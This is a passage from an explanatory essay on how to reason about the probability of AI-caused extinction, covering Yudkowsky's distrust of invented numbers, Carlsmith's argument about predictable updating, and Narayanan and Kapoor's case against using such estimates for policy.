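| Number of safety arguments | Chance that all fail, if fully independent | Chance that all fail, with a possible shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |
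| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If the arguments might share a mistake, the second lowers the estimated risk a great deal and the third hardly lowers it further. So Yudkowsky is right that no paper can remove the doubt completely, but a good one can still greatly reduce it. His suspicion about the figures also has some support. Although the collider study had three layers, Ord and colleagues treated even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw as generous to it. They could reply that three sections of one paper are far from independent, but how far is also a matter of judgement.

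Yudkowsky would rather debate the general question of whether society should ban physics experiments whenever it cannot be absolutely certain of the arguments that they are safe. He thinks people who consider a general rule will remember more past cases and notice more of a ban's drawbacks. But few people would want to ban all experiments or allow all of them, so the rule has to separate dangerous experiments from safe ones, which is hard to do without some idea of how likely each is to go wrong.

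*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large set of trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When waiting is also an option, somebody has to choose using rough probabilities from expert judgement. Yudkowsky could reply that NASA needed only to take the engineers' alarm seriously, and that a percentage would have added nothing.

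The collider formula affects the researcher's 10% differently. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly matters when the estimate is moderate, since it might change 10% to 10.001%. But arguments about future AI are far less secure than a physics calculation. Suppose the argument she has read implies a 10% risk, she thinks it has an even chance of being sound, and she would put the risk at 1% without it. Her overall probability is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%. If she states 10% but feels calmer than that, her feeling may reflect a doubt that she left out of her number.

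### The doomsday lottery

Yudkowsky tried two backward mappings on his own feelings about the collider, and they gave incompatible answers. He imagined a lottery device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. It alarmed him much more than the collider did, which suggests he put the collider's risk below one in a million. But in the statement-counting test, he expected more than one error in a million such claims, which suggests a risk above one in a million.

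He found the same conflict in his atheism. He would worry more about a device with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world than about one that would end it if the God of the Bible existed. Yet he did not think he could make a billion statements as secure as "There is no God" and be wrong only once.

Yudkowsky leaves both conflicts unresolved. He compares them to having two maps that disagree. Someone could scribble on one until it matched the other, but would have no more reason to trust either. He will change his judgements only when he can see that the change makes them more accurate.

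This is a reasonable defence against a hasty correction, because the conflict shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong. There are reasons to doubt both. A doomsday lottery is alarming partly because somebody has built a machine that can destroy the world, and it might go off by accident. Some of the alarm may therefore have nothing to do with the stated odds, and comparing the collider to the lottery would then make the collider look too safe. The statement-counting test may make the collider look too dangerous. *Advancing Certainty*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky's passage, argues that the image of a million statements is misleading and that people who fear overconfidence often overcorrect.

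The conflict is harder to leave unresolved when there is a choice to make. Suppose Yudkowsky had to allow either the collider or the lottery, and expected ten mistakes in a million statements as secure as the one about the collider. The collider alarms him less, so if he followed his feeling he would allow it. If he followed his expected error rate, he would allow the lottery, because the collider would carry 65,000 expected deaths against the lottery's 6,500. He can suspend judgement about the collider's true risk, but he cannot avoid favouring one answer when he acts.

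### Doing the math and burning it

Someone who distrusts invented numbers can still use them while thinking. Yudkowsky has recommended a procedure that people summarise as "do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut". The economist Alfred Marshall described a similar procedure for economic theory in a 1906 letter to the statistician Arthur Bowley, transcribed in *Alfred Marshall on Mathematics in Economics*. Marshall used mathematics as shorthand until he had finished his reasoning, translated the result into English, illustrated it with examples that matter in real life, and then burned the mathematics. If he could not find such examples, he burned the English too, which he said he did often.

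The version for decisions comes from a forum discussion, *Amanda Knox* (2011). Knox was an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murdering her flatmate and whom an appeal court had just acquitted. One participant recalled from memory three steps that Yudkowsky had suggested that summer:

1. List the relevant facts on both sides.
2. Give each fact a numerical weight for how strongly it points one way or the other.
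3. Burn the paper and go with your gut.

Yudkowsky replied that this was better than what he had actually said, and declared the "distorted version" to be his true teaching.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, recalled in 2016 how he had applied the idea to renting an apartment. The tenant adds the rent to the value of her commuting time, then does the right thing even if the math gives the wrong answer.

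Suppose a tenant is choosing between an apartment that costs $1,800 a month and is 20 minutes from work, and one that costs $1,500 and is 50 minutes away. She prefers the cheaper one, but at 40 trips a month it would add 20 hours of travel. If she values her time at $20 an hour, those hours are worth $400, so the cheaper apartment is $100 a month worse. She may well throw away that result, since she made up the $20. But she now knows about the 20 hours, and her gut feeling can reflect them.

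Marshall had learned early that the process of calculating can reveal useful things. In a recollection that David Reisman quotes, he describes translating John Stuart Mill's *Political Economy* into mathematics in the 1860s before forming an opinion of it. He found that Mill had not taken enough care to have as many equations as variables. Without that balance, a theory may have no definite solution, and a reader could easily miss the problem in Mill's prose.

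Salamon gives another reason to calculate first. People often avoid a fact because they assume it will force a decision. She once caught herself hurrying to buy a pizza before she could think about the cost. Once she promised herself that she could still have the pizza afterward, she no longer minded thinking about it. The researcher may likewise avoid working out her odds of extinction because she fears she would have to change careers if they were high. If she decides beforehand that she doesn't have to act on the result, she can look at it without that fear.

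The obvious objection is that this lets people keep whatever they believed before. The participant who recalled the three steps said he had used essentially this method to conclude that Knox was innocent. "It just felt like they were innocent," he said of Knox and her co-defendant. He had spent about ten minutes looking for evidence he might have missed and found none. He put the probability of her guilt at 5%, but meant only that he thought it very unlikely, and he doubted that he was wrong one time in 20 when he gave such estimates.

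The appeal court agreed with him, but the method would have supported the opposite belief just as well. In 2009, more than fifty forum users had given probabilities for Knox's guilt ranging from 0% to 99%. The person who said 99% could also have listed the facts, weighted them, burned the paper and gone on believing that she was guilty.

Marshall's rule about burning the English offers some protection, because it requires discarding any conclusion that has no real-life examples, however elegant the mathematics behind it. But the rule tests only the calculation, not the gut feeling, and no step in the 2011 version can overrule the gut feeling.

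The objection would be weaker if people had to say what the calculation left out before they overruled it. The tenant can still take the distant apartment because her sister lives next door, which the calculation left out. The researcher can set aside her 10% if she notices that she assumed governments would do nothing about AI. If she can say only that 10% feels too high, she is relying on the same feeling she had before she did the math.

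## The case for stating a number and correcting the feeling

If the researcher can discard her 10% merely because it feels too high, no calculation can correct her feeling. Some writers think she should usually correct the feeling instead. They advise her to state a number, even a made-up one, because a rough number can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in a feeling.

Scott Alexander argued for stating a number, even an invented one, in a 2013 essay, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, which is reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Science and Pseudoscience*. He describes a probability class in which the instructor supposed that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. A student objected that nobody knew the chance, so any figure would be invented. Alexander agrees that the 5% is invented, but says it still reflects people's knowledge that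 computers rarely break in any given month. Even if the true chance is 20%, a guess of 5% is closer to it than about 70% of the numbers between 0 and 100 would be.

It is easy to do better than a random number, though, and Yudkowsky claimed that a feeling can be more accurate than an invented number. Alexander replies with a well-known problem about mammograms. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors feel that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer. But of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and test positive, while about 950 are healthy and test positive, so her chance is 80 in 1,030, or 7.8%. Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common breast cancer is and guesses 10%. The calculation then gives 48%, which is badly wrong but still much closer to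 the right answer than 80%.

This doctor has to make up only one of her three figures and takes the other two from real patients, whereas the researcher has to make up all of hers. Alexander adds that medical formulas began as toys and now beat doctors' judgement in some cases. But doctors eventually learn which patients were ill and can use that to improve the formulas, and nobody can improve a formula for extinction that way.

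He doesn't think people should automatically accept the calculation over their intuition. Following arithmetic alone can lead people to give everything they own to a cult that promises an enormous reward with a tiny probability, and intuition helps them refuse such offers. He recommends using a made-up model as a second opinion, since it can't apply common sense but its errors differ from those of intuition.

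### Numbers that people can argue with

A number also helps people find out what they disagree about. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a debate in the US House of Representatives about a spending bill. A Democrat spoke of families in need and a Republican spoke of the wages of future generations. Karnofsky could not tell whether they disagreed about what the bill would do or about whose welfare mattered more. If each had given a probability that the bill would cause a recession, he would have known.

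Words such as "unlikely" are too vague for judging catastrophic risks. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander points out that reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy are both very unlikely, although the first is far more plausible. He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. He rejects the complaint that giving such a figure implies more knowledge than anyone has, because a percentage describes only the balance between outcomes. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin and also for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. A listener can ask separately how much evidence supports a figure.

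Asking matters because a speaker may not believe the figure either. Karnofsky warns about "modesty probabilities", where people give 1% or 10% to something that feels almost impossible because they don't think their judgement is reliable enough to justify a lower figure. The researcher's 10% could be one of these. If so, her calm fits her actual belief, which is that the risk is much lower.

Karnofsky also warns that people who think in probabilities can neglect knowledge that is hard to express as probabilities. Someone may expect trouble in an organisation where one person has two bosses, because successful organisations rarely work like that, but be unable to predict what will go wrong. He calls the approach "an interesting experiment" with a thin track record. He and Alexander give a general reason to write numbers down, but neither explains what the researcher should do when she has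 a number and still feels calm.

### Why calm may be weak evidence

Carlsmith takes up that problem in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). When he first heard about the danger from AI, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but he could not picture what it described. He could imagine the charred cities and starvation of a nuclear war, but when he thought about AI he only vaguely imagined tiny robots. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, someone passing through the kitchen suggested "whirling knives" when he asked how to imagine AI killing people.

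At the time, Carlsmith thought his calm was an important sign that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because feelings respond to what is near and concrete, and people can stay calm about a distant event that they fully expect. His first example is a young man leaving for war. If asked, the man might say that the trenches will be horrible and that some of his friends will die. But he is surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, and he doesn't feel the horror until he gets there. Carlsmith credits the comparison to the researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

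His other example is death. Everyone knows they will die, and feeling calm about it is not evidence that they won't. Yet a patient who sees her scans and hears an estimate in months often feels that she has learned something new.

Carlsmith noticed the same thing in his reactions to AI. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried a new one in the early 2020s, part of him was still surprised. In April 2023 he read a paper about a simulated town where 25 AI characters organised a Valentine's Day party, and it made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to someone building such a town, and a friend had told him months before that this sort of thing was coming. He had learned almost nothing new, so he already had any reason the paper gave him to change his mind.

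Carlsmith's examples of war and death favour his argument, because in both cases the evidence of danger was overwhelming. People also stay calm about many distant disasters that never arrive. The researcher's calm is evidence against danger only to the extent that calm is more common when there is no danger. If people in her position would feel calm 95% of the time when extinction was not coming and 85% of the time when it was, her calm should lower her estimate from 10% to about 9%.

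But if the researcher is calm because clever arguments have misled her before, her calm is a reason to doubt the argument for doom. In another essay in the same collection, Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and finding each obviously correct in turn. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so finding one convincing was no reason to change his mind. Carlsmith allows for such doubt. He still thinks that someone who doesn't feel what she claims to believe should stop and wonder why, and that people who urge others to ignore their gut feelings may be trying to get past a useful defence.

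### A fear that has not arrived yet

Carlsmith thinks feelings can also distort the number itself. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, a hypothetical future model when he wrote, will be "scary smart", however she defines that. She would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall probability of doom should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

But she has to answer before the model exists, and the frightening case doesn't worry her much while it is still far off. She guesses doom would be 20% likely if the model were scary smart, and her overall probability of doom comes to only 18%.

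| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of doom, judged on arrival | Chance of doom, judged from a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 is not scary smart | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall | | 42% | 18% |

If she hadn't separated the two cases, she might have gone by her current feeling and said 10%. Her view of how good the model is likely to be stays the same throughout, and the difference comes entirely from how she expects to judge it.

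Someone could exploit this with a bet. Suppose that a ticket pays $100 if doom happens, and that the money could be collected. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 if the model turns out scary smart, so she agrees now to sell one for $30 in that case. When the model does turn out scary smart, she puts doom at 50% and values the ticket at $50, but she still has to sell it for $30. If the buyer then offers it back for $45, she will accept and lose $15 overall, whether or not doom follows.

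Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he used a series of premises to estimate a 5% chance of doom from AI by 2070. One premise was that people would build sufficiently advanced AI systems by then, and he gave that a 65% chance. If doom requires such systems, its chance once they exist is 5% divided by 65%, or about 8%. So his figures implied that he would look at machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, and feel about 92% sure that things would be all right.

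Soon after publishing the report, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate. He didn't have to predict panic to make this correction, because if the 65% stays the same, his overall estimate passes 10% once the chance of doom given such systems passes about 15%.

The researcher can check her 10% in the same way. If she gives advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving, her 10% implies that she will put the chance of doom at 12.5% once it has arrived. She can ask whether she would give that number then. If she expects to say 40%, her number today should be 32%, unless she has a reason to distrust what she would say then.

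### How much more worried a person can expect to become

In the table, 42% is the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A coherent person's present probability is always an average of this kind, provided she trusts herself to respond sensibly to evidence, so she can't think a large rise is very likely.

Let *p* be her probability now, and let *q* be the chance that it will at some point reach *k* times *p*. Imagine that she stops revising the first time it gets there. With probability *q* she stops at *kp* or higher. Otherwise she ends up somewhere lower, but not below zero. The average of these final figures must equal *p*, so

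*p* ≥ *q* × *kp* + (1 − *q*) × 0.

Dividing both sides by *kp* gives *q* ≤ 1/*k*. So she should think there is at most a 50% chance that her probability will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold.

| Probability of doom now | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching 10% | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
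| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | Already there | 20% |

The first row is one in five million, a figure the philosopher David Thorstad once gave. Carlsmith uses it to show how much a very low number commits a person to. Suppose someone who holds it tries a new model and begins to feel that doom is at least 1% likely. She should have given this less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever happening. If the model's quality is what moved her, she should have thought a model that good was equally unlikely. But if she had thought such a model was more likely than not, seeing it could at most double her number, to 0.00004%.

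The rule also applies to people who are waiting for respectable opinion to change. A sceptic might say that she will keep her estimate below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for doom. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that this would raise her estimate to 2%, her estimate today should already be at least 0.2%.

The rule applies to survival too, so it constrains people who are almost certain of doom just as much. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% gives survival one chance in 10,000. She should think it at most 1% likely that future evidence will ever lower her estimate of doom to 99%.

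There is no matching limit on how likely a low probability is to fall. A reader of Carlsmith's essay gives the example of someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and has a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The weighted average is still 10%, although her estimate will more likely than not halve. Halving it raises her probability of survival only from 90% to 95%, a small proportional change.

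### When a rise is predictable

Carlsmith accepts that a coherent person can sometimes predict which way her probability will move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her probability will rise to 100%. She still shouldn't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

In that case the evidence will probably move her towards what she already thinks is true. This is common, and it suggests that people who think doom is unlikely should usually expect to grow calmer over time. They should expect progress in AI to stall, for instance, or researchers to find ways to see how the systems work. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself in 2021 whether he really expected that.

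But a person can also expect to become more worried about something she thinks won't happen, as in a case he takes from Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell her. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her probability of dying is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. She will probably pass the first mile without seeing the sign, and her probability of dying will then rise to 10%. There is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her probability will drop to zero, so the weighted average is still 8%.

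The beliefs behind the earlier table of p(doom) figures work the same way. A person who holds them gives an 8% chance that AI kills everyone this century, and should expect to raise that to 10% if superintelligence arrives. She can become more worried as AI improves without having made a mistake.

The rise is limited, however. If the passenger misses the sign and her estimate rises to 50%, the missing sign can't be the reason, since she had already allowed for it. Either she has seen something surprising about the size of the waterfall or she never believed her original 10%. Similarly, learning for certain that advanced systems would exist by 2070 could have raised Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 7.7%, but not above 10%.

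The example also assumes the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is until she is close. If she can hear it early, her probability may start to fall before she reaches the sign. Carlsmith thinks people will get at least some early clues about AI, though he worries that a dangerous system might look safe until it is too late. He objects to people who count every frightening development as confirmation of their view but don't count a lack of them as evidence against it.

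### Nervous flyers and people who get used to things

All of this assumes that the fear a person would feel close up should affect their estimate, which may not be true. The nervous flyer knows at home that a crash will seem much more likely to him on the plane, and Carlsmith agrees that he should not raise his estimate in advance. Carlsmith considers it a judgement call whether to trust a future feeling. With AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have much more information. He also trusts close experience in general for things that people find hard to take in from a distance, and gives the example of a soldier who knows what a casualty means, while a journalist may only have the right number.

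The soldier knows better than the journalist how terrible a casualty is, but he may have no better idea of how many there will be. Being close to a danger can make it more alarming without providing any evidence about how likely it is. In the GPT-6 example, the person is already supposing a scary smart model when she gives her 20%. Meeting one would justify a higher figure if it taught her something she had failed to imagine, such as how easily it deceives people, but not if it only frightened her.

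Carlsmith's method is therefore safest when the researcher can give a reason for the fear she predicts. The flyer has no such reason, and the crash rate shows that his fear is excessive. The researcher has nothing like the crash rate to check whether she is seeing the danger clearly or developing a phobia.

People may also react too little once a capability they feared arrives. Someone who expected to be terrified of a machine that could plan or pass a coding interview may see one do it while her daily life stays the same, and conclude that it can't be the dangerous thing she had in mind. If people are calm because they got used to each advance, their calm is no better informed than their earlier fear.

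Carlsmith recognises this tendency but doesn't accept it as a reason to dismiss every reassuring future feeling. If he expects to be more frightened later, he should be more frightened now. By the same reasoning, if he one day finds advanced AI less alarming than he expected, he should take that as evidence that he is missing something today. He doesn't explain how to tell whether he has learned something or just grown used to the danger, which could feel exactly alike. Someone could guard against this by writing down now which abilities or failures in an AI system would change her estimate, and by how much.

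The researcher can raise her number and plan accordingly while remaining as calm as she was. Carlsmith warns that trying to make doom vivid may be bad for some people, and he treats staying motivated and avoiding depression as a separate skill.

### Potatoes, moods and old mistakes

Rules about how probabilities should change can give silly results when the numbers are very small. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Her questioner objects that her number has risen ten billion times in a second, which she should have thought almost impossible. Carlsmith sides with her, because she was making up numbers under pressure rather than revising detailed beliefs about potatoes in the light of evidence.

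Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI are very different, and they are for anyone choosing between 5% and 10%. The difference is less clear for the one in five million that he uses against sceptics, which may also be a way of saying "no" to someone who insists on a number. Thorstad later called that figure too generous and doubted whether estimating the risk made sense at all. Carlsmith suspects this doubt is the more important disagreement. If someone's number was never a considered estimate, the fact that she later gave one 50,000 times higher is very weak evidence about whether her thinking was sound.

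Moods cause a similar difficulty with larger probabilities. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems to require too many specific things to happen, though his evidence has hardly changed. Grace suggests that people can keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, so their answers depend on which ones they are thinking about.

A coherent person can change her mind, but she shouldn't expect her probability to keep swinging forever. A reader of Carlsmith's essay cites a 2021 result by Augenblick that limits how much movement she should expect. The squares of the changes in her probability should add up, on average, to the drop in her uncertainty, defined as *p*(1 − *p*). If she starts at 10%, her uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It can't fall below zero, so the squares should total at most 0.09 on average. A change of ten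 percentage points adds 0.01, so if her number moves by ten points every day, the total will reach 0.09 in nine days, which is all the movement she should have expected for the rest of her life.

If the researcher's estimate changes with her mood, she can average her estimates. Suppose she would say 30% on one day in five and 5% on the other four. If her evidence stays the same and she has no reason to trust one mood over the other, she should say 10% every day. Carlsmith is not sure that the usual rules apply in the same way to people who can hold only part of their evidence in mind, so averaging is more a sensible fix than a strict requirement.

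The greater danger may be that people care too much about appearing consistent. Suppose someone who once said 0.00002% now finds 20% convincing, a millionfold rise. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for her to follow the 1/*k* rule and settle for a lower number because she hasn't seen million-to-one evidence. Her old number may simply have been far too low, in which case she should say "oops" and move to her best estimate. He views his own revision the same way. In 2021 he should have given less than a 50% chance to ever doubling his 5%, and he is not sure he has seen enough new evidence since then to justify doubling it, so he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

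This makes the rule useful for finding errors in a present estimate, but it is not a reason to hold back from correcting them. Someone could abuse the freedom to make corrections by excusing every change as the correction of an old mistake. But if she has already corrected her number three times, and it was too low each time, she has good reason to suspect that her fourth number is too low as well.

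### Whether anyone has such beliefs

Some readers think the argument assumes a kind of reasoner that doesn't exist. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that anybody has well-defined probabilities for all their beliefs in every possible future. He adds that a person can avoid losing money to a clever bookmaker by refusing the bets. He also points out that imagining her reaction to a later model gives a person no new information, so he thinks she should look directly at her reasons for expecting the model to be dangerous.

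He is right that she has no access to the future, but imagining it may still help her use what she already knows. In 2021, Carlsmith made the error of holding probabilities of 5% and 65% without noticing what they implied together. He could find the error by dividing one by the other, without a complete set of beliefs about every possible future. Refusing bets would have saved him money, but his numbers would still have conflicted.

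The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* extends the criticism by arguing that even if a perfect reasoner would have coherent probabilities for everything, it doesn't follow that ordinary people reason better by imitating that one part of her behaviour. A perfect reasoner also considers every possible hypothesis, for example, and a person who tried to do that would never finish. The post compares people who forecast AI to someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules or even what a card game is. He could assign probabilities to whatever he thinks might happen next, but he would do better to ask what game the others are playing.

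The GPT-6 calculation has this weakness because it divides the future by whether one model is scary smart. If the outcome depends mainly on something else, such as who controls the systems or whether governments cooperate, averaging those two cases correctly won't help much. The Violet Hour sees signs of a similar problem in the responses to Carlsmith's 2021 report. Several reviewers questioned how he had framed the steps or what he assumed would happen by default. They could all have given percentages for his premises, but readers could not have told from those percentages that the reviewers were picturing different futures.

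## The case for not relying on such numbers at all

Forecasters who state percentages may be picturing different futures, so a government that acts on those percentages cannot be sure what they refer to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such figures. Yudkowsky also objected to invented numbers, but he was often willing to rely on the feeling behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the feeling is no better a basis for public decisions than the number. They don't object to scholars, companies or private citizens making such forecasts.

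They also make a political argument that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because others are free to ignore them, but people aren't free to ignore a law. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, the people who lost out could fairly ask how it arrived at its 10% estimate.

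### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by using past cases, a model of the process or personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases, looking at how often similar drivers have crashed. Their answer might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, but they can tolerate that much variation.

Astronomers can use a model to estimate the probability of an asteroid impact large enough to ruin agriculture, although no one has witnessed one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough for crops to fail.

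This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has reliable equations for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, the estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control of such an AI. A reader of the essay adds that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

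That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on it still draws on past cases or a mental model, but doesn't have to show her reasoning. They add that such estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 100 or more, even among people who have studied the subject.

### Choosing comparison cases

One could object that no event exactly repeats an earlier one, so every forecast relies on comparisons. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that all events are unique in some way, depending on how the forecaster defines the *reference class*, the set of past cases to compare them with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had left by 2015, but a forecaster could look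 at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

The choice of comparison matters much more for extinction. The researcher could treat humanity as an ordinary mammal species. If such species last about a million years on average, the chance that one dies out in a given century is roughly 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. She could instead treat humanity as a species about to meet a more capable rival. If Neanderthals lasted very roughly 5,000 years after modern humans reached Europe, their chance of dying out was about 100 in 5,000 per century, or 2%.

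Both comparisons are reasonable and the arithmetic is the same, but one answer is 200 times the other. To choose between them, she has to decide how much an advanced AI would resemble a rival species, which is most of what she wanted to find out. She would still have to decide this if she averaged the two answers, because the average is about 1% if the Neanderthal comparison gets half the weight and about 0.2% if it gets a tenth. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both comparisons, because past extinctions of animals provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

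People can also agree on a model and still get very different answers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. In both, the disaster was a laboratory infection combined with a failure of biosecurity, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Ten ways to estimate an existential hazard

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. Of these, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

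They then graded ten methods from Very Low to High on four criteria: how well the method uses limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could apply it (accessibility), and how useful its results are for policy and communication. They call the grading informal.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as reasoning from how long humanity has existed | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
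| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which split a failure into steps | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also show how the steps affect one another | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
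| Surveys that pool many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Pooling that gives some people more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method came out best, and each received at least one grade of Low or worse. One person's opinion is easy to obtain but gets the lowest grade for handling uncertainty. Few people who offered such estimates mentioned calibration training or said how unsure they were. Beard and colleagues also noticed that the public may accept a famous person's figure more readily than a group's judgement.

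This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the evidence but not their remedy. Beard and colleagues think people need numbers to decide which dangers to work on, so they recommend better ways of getting them. They particularly favour methods such as the *Delphi technique*, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used this technique to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that exchanging reasons helps only if somebody in the group has good evidence to share.

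### Whether a good record can settle it

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate may ask people to trust her record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is also too different from predicting extinction.

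They also argue that a habit of exaggerating small risks may not show in a forecaster's record. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always states the true probability, while the other never states less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate one has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. The two disagree on only one event in a hundred, and luck affects their scores far more than the exaggeration does.

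Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A test made up only of rare events could be much shorter. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 one-in-a-million events would expect about three to happen, and would almost certainly see none. Such a test could reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor call such exaggeration undetectable. But it would show only how well she judges events like rare floods or bank failures, and that skill might not carry over to AI.

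When estimates of a risk cannot be tested, a shared bias could go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their answers would not remove a bias that most of them share.

### What a government could do without the number

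The choice between two guesses can decide policy. A 1% risk of extinction means a hundred times as many expected deaths as a 0.01% risk, and could justify far more drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to take such measures on such weak grounds. They also doubt that policymakers understand the figures. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%.

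Narayanan and Kapoor would still let governments use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on employment, if the outcome is clear enough to check. Even these forecasts can mislead because of how they define their terms. When the pair wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

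On extinction, they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader asked why policies should not also have to work well if the risk is high.

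This objection is serious because a government that adopts only policies worth having even if the risk is negligible will behave much as if it had put the risk near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. Their view of when a state may use its power is defensible, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

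*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a way of deciding without probabilities. People propose options and criticise them, repeating this for longer when more is at stake, then choose the option that best survives criticism. A government could debate AI policy this way and give citizens the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor want them to have. But "this law would be pointless if the danger is remote" is a strong criticism only if the danger is remote, so the debate would still require a judgement of likelihood.

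### Whether refusing a number avoids a judgement

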